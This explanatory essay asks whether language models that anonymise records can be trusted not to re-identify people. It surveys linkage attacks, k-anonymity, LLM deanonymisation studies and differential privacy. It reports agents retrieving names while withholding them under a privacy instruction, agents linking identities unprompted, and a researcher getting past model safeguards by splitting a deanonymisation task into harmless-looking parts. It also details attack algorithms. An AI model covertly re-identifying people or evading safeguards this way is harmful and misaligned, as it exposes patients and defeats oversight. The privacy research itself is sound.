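# Trusting AI systems to protect private information they could reconstruct

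## The question: a protector that could also break the protection

Anonymisation means changing data so that the people in it should no longer be identifiable. Hospitals, statistical offices and companies do it before they share records. For a long time, people anonymised letters and notes by striking out names, dates and addresses, by hand or with simple software. Language models now do this work too, and often do it better. The same models can often work out who an anonymised text is about, so an organisation that hands them private records has to ask what grounds it has for trusting them and whether anyone can check.

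Suppose a hospital asks a language model to remove patients' identities from ten thousand letters before giving them to researchers. The model can search the web to check whether an unfamiliar word is a drug or a local clinic, and to test a finished letter by trying to find the patient. One letter is about a woman who coaches a junior rowing team, lives on the fourteenth floor of a block with a broken lift, and came in on 3 March with a rare blood disorder. The model deletes her name and hospital number, but the remaining details may still identify her, and any search about her sends details from the letter outside the hospital.

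A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables it to follow written instructions, answer questions and rewrite documents. It also leaves many facts in the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A search-enabled agent is a language model connected to a search engine. The model writes a query, software returns the pages it finds, and the model either writes another query or answers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) used such agents for the reverse of the hospital's task. Each agent received a description of an internet user, without names or account handles, and had to search, compare sources and propose a real identity.

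### Identifiers, attackers and guarantees

The patient's name and hospital number are direct identifiers, which can each identify her on their own. Her coaching job, her home and her admission date are quasi-identifiers, which identify nobody alone but may do so in combination. NIST, the US standards agency, traces the distinction to the 1990s, when organisations released files stripped of names and Social Security numbers and researchers found they could identify people from what remained. To do this, an attacker needs auxiliary information, which is anything they know or can look up besides the protected data. Here that might be a local news story about the rowing team, or a neighbour's memory of the lift.

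Hospital records are full of details that can identify a patient in combination. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues worked with cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), they point out that a named facility, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child even after every standard identifier has been removed. Deleting all such details is rarely an option, because researchers want the diagnosis and the date. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) notes that the context a search-enabled agent can cross-reference is often what makes the text valuable.

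Re-identification means linking an anonymised record to a particular person. Reconstruction is broader and means recovering any protected information from what remains, whether an identity, a single attribute or a whole record. The hospital is the curator, the party that holds the raw data and decides what to release.

To judge whether a release is safe, the curator needs an attacker model, which describes what the attacker knows, can do and wants. The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, uses one called the motivated intruder. Its guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, describes a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The guidance includes AI chatbots among the intruder's sources and covers intruders who have permission to see the data. The hospital's own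 AI model fits most of this description because it is competent, can search and has permission, but it is unclear whether anything would lead it to try to identify someone.

Evidence that an attacker will fail can take two forms. A formal guarantee is a property proved to hold for every attacker within stated assumptions. Empirical assurance comes from tests and attacks that someone actually tried, and it covers only those. *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification* is a good example of the empirical kind. A mid-sized model processed 3,000 emergency-department notes and left a name in only four, and one of those names was a patient's. That is strong evidence about names in similar notes, but it doesn't show whether a reader with a search engine could identify a patient from everything else. Such results also may not hold on other data. *A local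 language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a neural model that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes from outside its training data, where dictionary-based tools found 97%.

### Three jobs

Organisations give models at least three jobs that people tend to discuss together, although they can go wrong in different places.

The hospital uses the model to rewrite letters for release. The model sees the names from the start, so the main risk is that it leaves identifying details in the text. Outsiders can test for this by trying to identify people from the rewritten letters.

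A model may also summarize raw records. The hospital might ask it what patients complain about most, without releasing any of their letters. A summary can still expose a patient if it is so specific that it describes only one person. This is hard to check, because the arrangement is meant to keep people from reading the records.

The last job is working on data under an instruction not to identify anyone. The researchers who receive the letters may well use a model to analyse them, perhaps the same one. The names are gone by then, but the model could infer them. If it did so without writing a name in its answer, a check of the answer would find nothing wrong.

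### The argument against trust

The case against relying on the model has five premises.

1. To protect the information, the model must read it.
2. A model able to judge which details identify a person is able to identify people from such details.
3. The model may use that ability without visible sign.
4. Nobody can reliably remove the ability.
5. No available test rules out its use.

So trust that rests on the model alone is not warranted.

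It is hard to dispute that the model must read the private information, although a curator can limit what it sees by stripping the direct identifiers first. It is less certain that a model able to judge whether details are identifying could also identify the person. Recognising "Mark Wallace Tower" as a hospital building takes local knowledge but no idea who the patient is. Judging whether a job, an illness and a date single someone out is much closer to searching for that person.

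In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from public facts about real people and had models try to name the person behind each one. They then trained a small model on records of those attacks to mark the passages that gave people away. Deleting those passages, under 3% of the text, cut the attackers' average success from 75% to 35% on a test sample of 143 interviews. Wen and Li did not test the small model as an attacker, so it may not be able to identify people itself. But it learned from stronger models that could, so the dangerous ability was still needed during training, though not on the text to be protected.

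The same study has the most direct evidence for the claim about hidden use. When Wen and Li added an instruction not to re-identify anyone, correct naming fell from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where the agent withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its searches. The test was harsher than the hospital's situation because the agents were also asked to identify the interviewee, which conflicted with the added instruction. Still, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes link people to identities during harmless tasks, without being asked to. How visible this is depends on what the curator records. Wen and Li saw it because they logged each agent's queries and the pages it retrieved, but a model that recognises someone from its weights alone leaves no such log.

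With search switched off, three of the models still named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews, so removing the search tool leaves part of the ability in place. This is the simplest reason to doubt that anyone can take the ability away. The people identified had publicised themselves on Reddit, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary patients. The premise depends on whether developers can remove the rest of the ability from the models' weights, which is a separate technical question.

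With the privacy instruction, two of the model configurations never named the right person. A test that scored only answers would have passed both, although one of them had retrieved the person's name in 62% of the interviews. A better test would include the search log. But "rules out" means for every letter and every prompt, and any test covers only some of them.

The conclusion therefore depends largely on what "warranted" means. If it means that misuse is impossible, the conclusion follows easily, but it would also follow for almost any protector. Data protection law sets a lower standard. The ICO says the risk of identification must be "sufficiently remote" but need not be zero. By that standard, a hospital might still be entitled to rely on the model even if its ability to reconstruct private information were permanent and the tests were incomplete, provided that someone could show that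 misuse was rare enough. The two sides ought to be arguing about whether anyone can show this.

### The case for delegation

All five premises also apply to the clerk who would otherwise do the work. The clerk has to read the letters, and may know the town well enough to recognise the rowing coach without anyone noticing. No job interview can rule that out, and nobody can make the clerk forget. The ICO's guidance includes a similar case, in which an employee works out that an absence figure refers to a colleague on long-term sick leave. A human reader is still a threat, but a lesser one than a model, because people are worse at identifying the subjects of anonymised texts, at least when the subjects are well known. In 2023 *Man vs the machine in the struggle for effective text anonymisation* reported that a GPT model outperformed human readers almost threefold at recognising celebrities in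 such texts.

Human readers also miss identifiers. Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues (2008), in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, reported that one person found on average about 81% of the identifiers in nursing notes, and two people together about 94%. *Towards Automatic Generation of Shareable Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Neural Language Models* (2019) cites results for 14 clinicians who reviewed 130 notes and individually found between 63% and 94% of the identifiers. Clinicians did better in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, where two annotators' markings agreed almost completely. Every disagreement came from one of them overlooking an identifying word rather than from a difference in judgment.

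Manual review is also slow. Clinicians in the earlier work by Neamatullah's group reviewed about 18,000 words an hour. At that rate, one person would need around 16 hours for the group's test set of 1,836 short nursing notes, and large hospital archives would be impractical. But this is a reason to use software in general. The group's program, built from dictionaries and pattern rules, already did about as well as two people, and a program of that kind could not re-identify anybody.

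Language models have a particular advantage in using context. Palacios and colleagues ran eight of them on 100 notes that trained annotators had marked up by hand. The best model found 96% of the marked identifiers, against 80% for the better of two purpose-built programs. The models also redacted 414 items that the annotators had not marked, many of them local terms such as operating-room codes and building names. The usual scoring counts these as errors, but an expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be real identifiers. Those 49 came from the ten notes where models and annotators differed most, so the review does not show that all 414 redactions were correct, but it does show that the models found identifiers the annotators had missed. Under a general instruction, the best model still missed 61 institutional identifiers, and it found 48 of those only after the researchers told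 it which kinds of local term to look for.

Trust in people rests on thin evidence as well. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, report that British researchers get access to patient text after they take training, their project is vetted, and both they and their employer sign an agreement. Ford and colleagues know of no UK case in which sharing health data led to a patient's re-identification. This is some evidence that researchers can be trusted, but it would not reveal a researcher who recognised a patient and told no one.

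The comparison has limits, most of which give more reason to trust people than models. A doctor who breaks confidentiality can lose a career, and the ICO treats professionals under such duties as unlikely intruders, but nothing comparable deters a model. The law may not cover re-identification by a model either. In *Is Data De-Identification Dead?*, the Canadian law professor Geist observes that those who proposed bans on re-identification had deliberate acts in mind and did not foresee a system that pieces together an identity while answering a routine prompt. A fault in a widely used model can also recur in every hospital that runs it, while a clerk's lapse affects only the letters on one desk.

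### Trusting a model and trusting a system

The British arrangements that Ford and colleagues describe rely on access controls as well as the researchers' good character. The researchers work inside a controlled computing environment, much as readers use a reference library. They cannot bring in other datasets without approval, and staff can check results before the results leave the environment. A dishonest researcher who got past the vetting would still have little to match the letters against.

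Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, apply the same idea to models. They say we ordinarily trust a go-between to be honest, and they propose relying instead on what a model can do within its constraints. The model keeps no memory between uses, and fixed rules govern what goes in and what comes out. In their smallest example, two people want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. The model receives both figures and may answer only "first" or "second". Whatever its training has disposed it to do, that answer can reveal little else about their wealth. They concede that this assurance is weaker than a cryptographic proof.

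The hospital could move some way in this direction by switching off search, running the model on its own machines and wiping its memory after each letter, but each step has a drawback. The strongest models are mostly hosted services, and according to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, hospital policy and data agreements often forbid sending notes to them. Keeping the letters in-house may therefore mean using a weaker model. Cutting the model off from other datasets also doesn't remove what it already holds in its weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a system of this type on protected hardware and found that the hardware was not enough by itself, because a model can still reveal private details in its output. It is possible to design a guarantee that holds whatever the model does, but it would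 have to limit the output, and the hospital wants whole, readable letters.

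## Re-identification: how removed identities are recovered

Most re-identification works by linkage. An attacker has a file without names, finds a second file with names, and matches the two on the columns they share. In the invented example below, the first table was released by a hospital and the second comes from a public voter list.

| Birth date | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
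| 12 May 1961 | F | 02139 | asthma |
| 12 May 1961 | M | 02139 | depression |
| 3 October 1974 | F | 02141 | diabetes |

| Name | Birth date | Sex | ZIP code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Hale | 12 May 1961 | F | 02138 |
| Daniel Orr | 12 May 1961 | M | 02139 |
| Ann Pike | 8 January 1974 | F | 02141 |

Daniel Orr is the only voter whose birth date, sex and ZIP code match a row in the hospital file, so the attacker concludes that he has depression. His birth date and ZIP code alone would not have been enough, because another patient shares both.

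Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It held 54,805 voters. Five ZIP codes, two sexes and 100 years of birth dates allow 365,000 combinations, so a voter had a good chance of having a unique combination. From 1990 census figures, Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and full birth date were likely to single out 87% of the US population. The estimate fell to 53% with town instead of ZIP code, and to 18% with county.

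The famous 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap because Sweeney's paper gave too little detail about its method. Golle's own method is easy to check. The census gives the number of people, n, who share a sex, a birth year and a ZIP code. If births are spread evenly over the year, the chance that a person shares a birthday with none of the others is (364/365)^(n−1). For Americans under 50, the median group has about 200 people, so a person in it has a 58% chance of being unique. If only the year of birth is known, rather than the exact birthday, the share of people who are unique drops from 63% to 0.2%.

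Sweeney's best-known match was William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* recounts that she identified his medical information using the birth date, sex and ZIP code in a voter list.

Location and search data can also single people out. De Montjoye and colleagues (2013) found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to pick out 95% of the people in a mobile-phone dataset. In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of several hundred thousand users, with numbers in place of their names. *New York Times* reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia, who had searched for local services and for people with her surname.

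### The Netflix ratings

Two months after the AOL release, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed the names and told contestants that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, because the file was only a sample and Netflix had altered some of the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets*, showed that removing identities gave little protection. An attacker who knows a few films the target has watched, and roughly how and when the target rated them, can use their algorithm to look for the target's record.

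1. For each record in the file, it compares the attacker's notes with the record, film by film, and gives points for a close rating and a close date.
2. It multiplies the points for each film by 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated that film. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.
3. It adds up the weighted points to get a score for the record.
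4. Once every record has a score, it subtracts the second-best score from the best and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores. Unless the result is above 1.5, it reports no match.

The score falls gradually as the attacker's notes diverge from the record. In effect, each film adds e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30) points, where r is the difference in stars and d the difference in days. A perfect match scores 2, and a film that is off by one star and two weeks still scores about 1.14. If the attacker is entirely wrong about a film, only that film's points are lost. A curator therefore gains very little by adding small errors to the data. Netflix seems to have added hardly any. When Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the published records of two acquaintances with their real histories, they found differences in 1 of one person's 306 ratings and 5 of the other's 229.

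The gap between the best and second-best scores matters because Netflix had published records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the target might not be in the file. Some record always scores highest, but when it is a false match, others usually score almost as high. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting the target's record and running the algorithm again. In most cases it correctly reported no match.

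The attacker could single out 99% of records by knowing eight films and their dates to within two weeks, even if two of the films were wrong. Knowing two films and their dates to within three days was enough for 68%. The attack worked because people's viewing varied so much that most subscribers had nobody else in the file with even a roughly similar list of films.

Those percentages assume that the attacker already has the notes. To test whether real notes would work, Narayanan and Shmatikov used the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb. They found two apparent matches, whose scores were 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up's. The gap was no more than 2 for nearly all the other users. Nobody confirmed the two identities, and the sample cannot be used to estimate how many IMDb users an attacker could find. But the matched records contained many ratings that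 the users had not made public, including some of political and religious films. Language-model agents have since repeated the attack.

The Netflix result also undermines the usual way of preparing data for release, in which the curator decides in advance which columns are quasi-identifiers and protects those. Any film can help identify a subscriber if the attacker knows they watched it, and the useful films differ between subscribers.

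### Hiding people in groups

In 1998 Samarati and Sweeney proposed k-anonymity as a defence against linkage. A file is k-anonymous if every row agrees with at least k−1 other rows on all the quasi-identifiers. The curator achieves this by deleting values or making them coarser, for instance by replacing a birth date with a birth year. A common choice for k is 5.

The table below shows four invented patients and a 2-anonymous version of their records, in which the curator treated both columns as quasi-identifiers. An asterisk marks a hidden value, and the released file leaves out the names.

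| Patient | Over 60 | Diabetic | Over 60, as released | Diabetic, as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes | * |
| Ben | yes | no | yes | * |
| Cara | no | no | no | no |
| Dev | no | no | no | no |

Every released row now matches at least one other, but the file still reveals information. Anyone who knows that Cara is in it and is under 60 learns that she isn't diabetic, without knowing which row is hers. This weakness is well known, and later versions of k-anonymity require some variety within each group.

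The asterisks are also informative. A curator who wants the data to stay useful hides no more than necessary. If Ada and Ben had both been diabetic, their rows would already have matched, and the curator would have had no reason to hide anything. So one of them must be diabetic and the other not, and a reader can write out all four original rows. Someone who knows that Ben isn't diabetic now knows that Ada is.

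Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, calls this kind of attack downcoding and proves that it can work on a large scale. The proof covers every method that coarsens values along a fixed hierarchy, such as city, country and continent, and never coarsens them further than k-anonymity requires. For any such method, an attacker can recover hidden detail in a fixed share of the records of some datasets, with near certainty. The attacker needs to know the general pattern of the data but nothing about any individual in it.

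Cohen's proof refutes the assumption by defenders of k-anonymity that it must protect people if the curator treats every column as a quasi-identifier. The proof doesn't show that real releases are vulnerable to downcoding. It needs many columns and uses data that Cohen constructed, and Cohen had not tried the attack on actual anonymisation software. As far as Cohen knows, none of the free packages guarantees that it hides as little as possible.

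Cohen's attack on a real dataset was much simpler. Harvard and MIT had published the records of 476,532 students on edX, their online course platform. They had made the file 5-anonymous for each of 17 overlapping sets of quasi-identifiers, but not for all the columns together, and the full combination made 33,925 students (7.1%) unique. Many students had left their age or sex blank, which makes a match less certain, but 9,125 were still unique after Cohen allowed for this. The file didn't fully meet the curators' own standard either. After grouping students by the courses they took, the curators deleted some rows for other reasons, which left 245 students alone in their groups.

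Cohen then searched LinkedIn for 135 of the most exposed students and found three, with an estimated confidence of 90–95%. Their profiles listed the courses they had completed, and the edX file also showed courses they had started but not finished.

### The dispute over real-world risk

Three students is not many, and some researchers think the literature as a whole exaggerates the danger. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found 14 published attacks, which re-identified about a quarter of the records on average. Most of the studies were small, and the curator had followed existing standards for de-identification in only two. One of those two involved health data, and the attackers correctly identified 0.013% of the records.

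*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) challenges the most famous case of re-identification. The main objection from Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, concerns "the myth of the perfect population register", as reported by IAPP (2012), the privacy professionals' association. A match with a voter list is certain only if the list includes everyone the medical record could belong to, and voter lists leave out children, non-citizens and anyone who hasn't registered. In the example of Daniel Orr, another man born on 12 May 1961 might live in the same ZIP code without being registered to vote, and the medical record showing depression might be his.

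In a set of slides, Barth-Jones (2015) complains that researchers confuse being unique in a sample, being unique in the population, and being linkable to a name. The 87% and 63% figures measure uniqueness in the population. A later experiment by Sweeney gives some idea of how many such people an attacker can name. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that 579 volunteers in the Personal Genome Project had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney's team put names to 241 of them, or 42%, and the project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames and variants as correct. The 42% rate is well below 63%, as Barth-Jones would expect, but it would still alarm any hospital.

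Rules have also changed since the Weld case. Barth-Jones (2014), in *Re-Identification Risk*, credits the US health privacy law, HIPAA, with dramatically reducing the risk for de-identified health data since 2003. Golle's figures make this plausible for basic demographics, because one of the methods HIPAA allows keeps only the year of most dates. They give less reason for confidence about files with many columns. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, modelled how likely a match is to be correct when a file covers only part of the population. They estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Gaps in a register therefore protect people much less when an attacker has fifteen columns rather than three.

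The argument sharpened in 2014, after Cavoukian and Castro published a report defending de-identification. Narayanan and Felten (2014) replied in *No silver bullet* that there is no evidence that de-identification works, in theory or in practice. They also called attempts to quantify its effectiveness unscientific, according to CITP's *No silver bullet*, a summary on a Princeton blog. El Emam and Arbuckle answered in *De-Identification* that this was misleading and that nobody had claimed de-identification was a silver bullet.

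Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. El Emam's side counts researchers' attacks and finds few successes against carefully prepared data, while Narayanan and Felten ask what would stop the next attack. The count is useful, but it covers only published attacks and offers little evidence about methods nobody had yet invented. However, a hospital can't judge how likely an attack is just from knowing that it is possible. Cohen offers the edX file as a counterexample to the claim that only careless releases fail, since Harvard professors with privacy expertise oversaw it and it followed the relevant education law. The counterexample seems valid, although three uncertain matches don't show that attacks on such files are common.

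Narayanan and Felten's stronger argument, made with Huey in *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (2015), is that nobody can take back data once it is public, while the techniques for analysing it improve and more datasets appear to match it against. A low success rate therefore reflects only what attackers could do when it was measured.

### What language models changed

Before language models, an attacker needed either data in tables or a person to read through the text. The Netflix algorithm can't process a patient's letter, and the reporters who traced the AOL user worked by hand. So text was often safe in practice, because identifying its author or subject took too much effort.

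Staab and colleagues (2024) took an early step towards removing that protection by showing that language models could infer a writer's location, occupation or income from ordinary online posts. A skilled human investigator could use the same clues, but the model did the work much more cheaply. For some time, though, researchers still worked by hand to get from these attributes to a name.

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues automated the whole process in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They first tested AI agents that could search the web on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. These users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check the agents' answers. With those links removed, the agents identified 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

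Search engines are hard to study because outsiders can't see how they rank results, so Lermen and colleagues also built a four-stage method that matches people between two fixed collections of profiles. First, a language model extracts clues from each person's posts, such as jobs, places and interests, and writes a short summary. Software then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the candidates closest to the target. Next, a language model reasons over this shortlist and picks the best match, if there is one. Finally, the system estimates how reliable the match is, so that the attacker can discard weak guesses. The Netflix attack used the gap between the best and second-best scores for the same purpose.

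The researchers report precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that are correct, and recall, the share of the people who could be found whom the attacker correctly identifies. An attacker who guesses only when more confident gains precision but loses recall.

In the first test, the system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' Hacker News accounts among about 89,000 candidates. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix algorithm to use details such as employers, schools and cities.

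| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix algorithm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Embeddings find many people, but they also produce too many high-confidence false matches. Most of the gain at 99% precision comes from having a model read the candidate matches and check the details.

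For the second test, the researchers used film discussions on Reddit. They split each of 9,781 users into two artificial profiles, one from a general film forum and one from smaller specialist forums, and asked the system to pair them up. This was much harder, with recall of only 8.5% at 90% precision, partly because nearly half of the users had just one film in common between their two profiles. Recall rose to 48.1% for users with ten or more films in common.

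The third test split each Reddit user's history into two parts, a year apart. The system had to find 5,000 people among 10,000 candidates. To set the system's confidence in each proposed match, a model compared the matches two at a time and ranked them. The system found about a third of the users at 99% precision, while the adapted Netflix algorithm found almost nobody even at 90%.

Across these tests, the language-model methods reached up to 68% recall at 90% precision, compared with near zero for the best method without language models. Larger candidate pools make the task harder, but only gradually. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. A rough extrapolation gives about 45% for a million candidates.

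All these figures assume that everyone the attacker looks for is somewhere in the pool. In reality many won't be, which is Barth-Jones's point about incomplete registers in another form. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for its effect:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1−π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have a true match in the pool. T is how often the attacker finds that match, M is how often the attacker picks the wrong person when a true match exists, and F is how often the attacker names someone when there is no match. Suppose, for illustration, that T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 1%. If every target is in the pool, precision, the share of the attacker's identifications that are correct, is 96%. If only 1% of targets are in the pool, precision falls to 33%.

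The researchers estimate that their attack would still reach about 9% recall at 90% precision if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This estimate depends on there having been no false alarms, at the chosen level of confidence, among the 5,000 profiles without a match that they tested. By their own formula, a single false alarm would have cut precision to about 4%, and 5,000 profiles are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is low enough for 90% precision.

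The people in these tests were also easier to find than most. Users who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. The models may also have seen some of the posts during training. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge all this, and cite a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although they did well on Wikipedia articles. Hospital letters may be closer to the court decisions, since a patient's illness usually leaves few public traces.

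### The Anthropic interviews

Attacks on text redacted for a real release are better evidence, although nobody has a list of the correct identities to check the results against. On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, 125 of them with scientists, in which an AI interviewer asked people how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details, and the script for the general workforce interviews told participants that what they said "won't be personally attributed to you".

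*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the scientists' interviews. A model first picked out 24 that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for publications matching each project and rated its confidence in each candidate. It gave its highest rating in seven cases, and Li accepted six of them after checking all seven by hand. Some of the works were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the choice to that group.

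Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Li got past the models' safeguards by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The AI interviewer's follow-up questions had inadvertently drawn out details that made the projects easier to recognise. Lermen and colleagues later tried to identify the scientists in 33 of the interviews without dividing up the task. Their agent named 11 people, and they judged nine of the names to be correct.

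The six re-identified interviews are 25% of those that mentioned a publication, but about 5% of all the interviews with scientists. Two later studies covered the full set of 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* applied Li's method and classified 53 interviews as re-identifiable, including cases where the evidence pointed to a small group such as a paper's co-authors. Wen and Li used several rounds of verification and counted 43, or 3.4%. None of these studies could check its matches against the participants' real names, so some may be wrong. Other participants may also be identifiable in ways that nobody tried.

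This is why Wen and Li built synthetic interviews, for which they knew the right answer. The five best model configurations named the correct person in 47–48% of the interviews, though the people to be identified had all publicised themselves. The main obstacle was getting the right name into the search results. When it appeared there, the models gave it as their answer in 91% of cases. The models' confidence was also a good guide to whether their answers were correct. For the six strongest configurations with search, keeping only the high-confidence answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker working through thousands of records could therefore discard most of the mistakes without checking them by hand.

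Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, suggesting that it take the dataset down and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and that it regarded the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It changed the dataset's description to make the consent clearer. As of 8 January 2026, it had taken no further action.

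Even if participants understood what they were consenting to, they could not have known how identifiable they would later become. In the seventh of the cases the agent rated most highly, the interviewee's main project was probably still under review at a journal. The agent had found earlier, closely related papers by an overlapping group of authors, but Li left the case out of the count because the project's own paper was not yet public. Once the paper is public, the same search may well find its authors, even though the interview will be unchanged.

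## Differential privacy: a limit that does not depend on the attacker's skill

A curator who deletes names, shortens dates or hides patients in groups has to guess what attackers know and what they can do with it. In the early 2000s several theoretical computer scientists began looking for a definition of privacy that did not depend on such guesses.

Differential privacy researchers worked mainly on published statistics rather than on records or letters. Dwork's *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* distinguishes the privacy risk of publishing statistics from failures to control who sees personal information and how they use it. Even if nobody steals a hospital's files and every employee follows the rules, the totals it publishes can still reveal private information about patients.

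### Recovering records from totals

Suppose a hospital refuses to answer questions about individual patients but will say how many people in any group of three have diabetes. An attacker asks about four patients, three at a time.

| Group | Number with diabetes |
|---|---|
| Eli, Faye, Gus | 2 |
| Eli, Faye, Hana | 1 |
| Eli, Gus, Hana | 2 |
| Faye, Gus, Hana | 1 |

No single answer shows whether a particular patient has diabetes. But each patient is in three of the four groups, so the answers count every diabetic three times. They add up to 6, so there must be two diabetics. Only one of them is among Faye, Gus and Hana, so the other is Eli. The same reasoning shows that Gus is the second diabetic, so Faye and Hana don't have the disease.

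Adding small errors to the hospital's answers is not enough to protect its patients. Suppose the hospital reports how many people in every possible group of its patients have diabetes, always to within E of the truth. The attacker looks for any list of diabetics that agrees with all the answers to within E. Some patients with diabetes may be missing from that list. The hospital's answer for this group is within E of zero, because none of them are on the list, and within E of the group's size, because they all have diabetes. The group therefore has at most 2E members. The same argument applies to patients whom the list wrongly includes, so the list is wrong about at most 4E people. With 10,000 patients and errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 96% of them right.

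Asking about every possible group of 10,000 patients would take 2^10,000 questions, more than any hospital would answer. Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that an attacker needs far fewer. As *The Geometry of Differential Privacy* (2012) restates their result, if the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker can recover almost everyone's value from answers about slightly more than n random groups drawn from n people. This is true however the curator produces the errors. To protect people's values while answering that many questions, the curator must therefore accept errors of roughly √n or more, which is 100 for 10,000 patients.

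### Inferences that no curator can prevent

The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977 that a database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful release can meet this standard. In their example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is secret, and an attacker knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Once someone publishes the average heights of women by nationality, the attacker can work out her height.

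Adding noise to the averages would not solve the problem, because they have to stay roughly right to be worth publishing. The general proof uses the same idea. If people learn something new from a release, there is some harmless-looking auxiliary information that would expose a secret when combined with it.

This can happen even if Gross is not in the database, so deleting her record would not protect her. Dwork therefore set a more modest goal of limiting how much including a person's record adds to what an attacker can learn about that person.

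### The definition

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues put this goal into mathematical form in 2006. In the version now in wide use, a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if the following holds for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- D and D′ are two versions of the data. In one, for example, Eli has diabetes, and in the other he does not.
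- M is whatever the curator does to turn the data into a release. It has to involve chance, usually in the form of random noise, and the probabilities refer to that chance alone.
- S can be any collection of releases, such as all those that put the number of diabetics above 40.
- The number e is about 2.718, and e^ε is the largest factor by which one person's record can change a probability. If ε and δ were both zero, every release would be equally likely whatever the data contained, and so would carry no information.
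- δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break the limit set by ε.

δ has to be very small. A curator who picked one patient at random out of n and published that patient's whole file would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Curators therefore choose a δ far below one divided by the number of people in the data.

The definition does not refer to an attacker's knowledge, computing power or aims. Because it covers every pair D and D′, the guarantee holds even when the attacker knows every record except one.

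### Adding noise to a count

The simplest way to meet the definition is to add noise to a count. Changing one person's record can change the number of diabetics by at most 1. The curator adds to this count a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero, falls off equally on both sides, and has density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|) at x.

Suppose the true count is 40 without Eli's diabetes and 41 with it. The likelihood of publishing some number y is proportional to e^(−ε|y−40|) in the first case and e^(−ε|y−41|) in the second. The distances from y to 40 and from y to 41 differ by at most 1, so the ratio of the two likelihoods is at most e^ε. The release is therefore differentially private with δ = 0.

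The size of the noise exceeds t with probability e^(−εt). At ε = 1, the published count is within 3 of the true count 95% of the time, and at ε = 0.1 it is within 30. The noise is the same whether the true count is 40 or 40,000, so differential privacy reduces accuracy very little for large populations and a great deal for small ones.

### Repeated releases and later analysis

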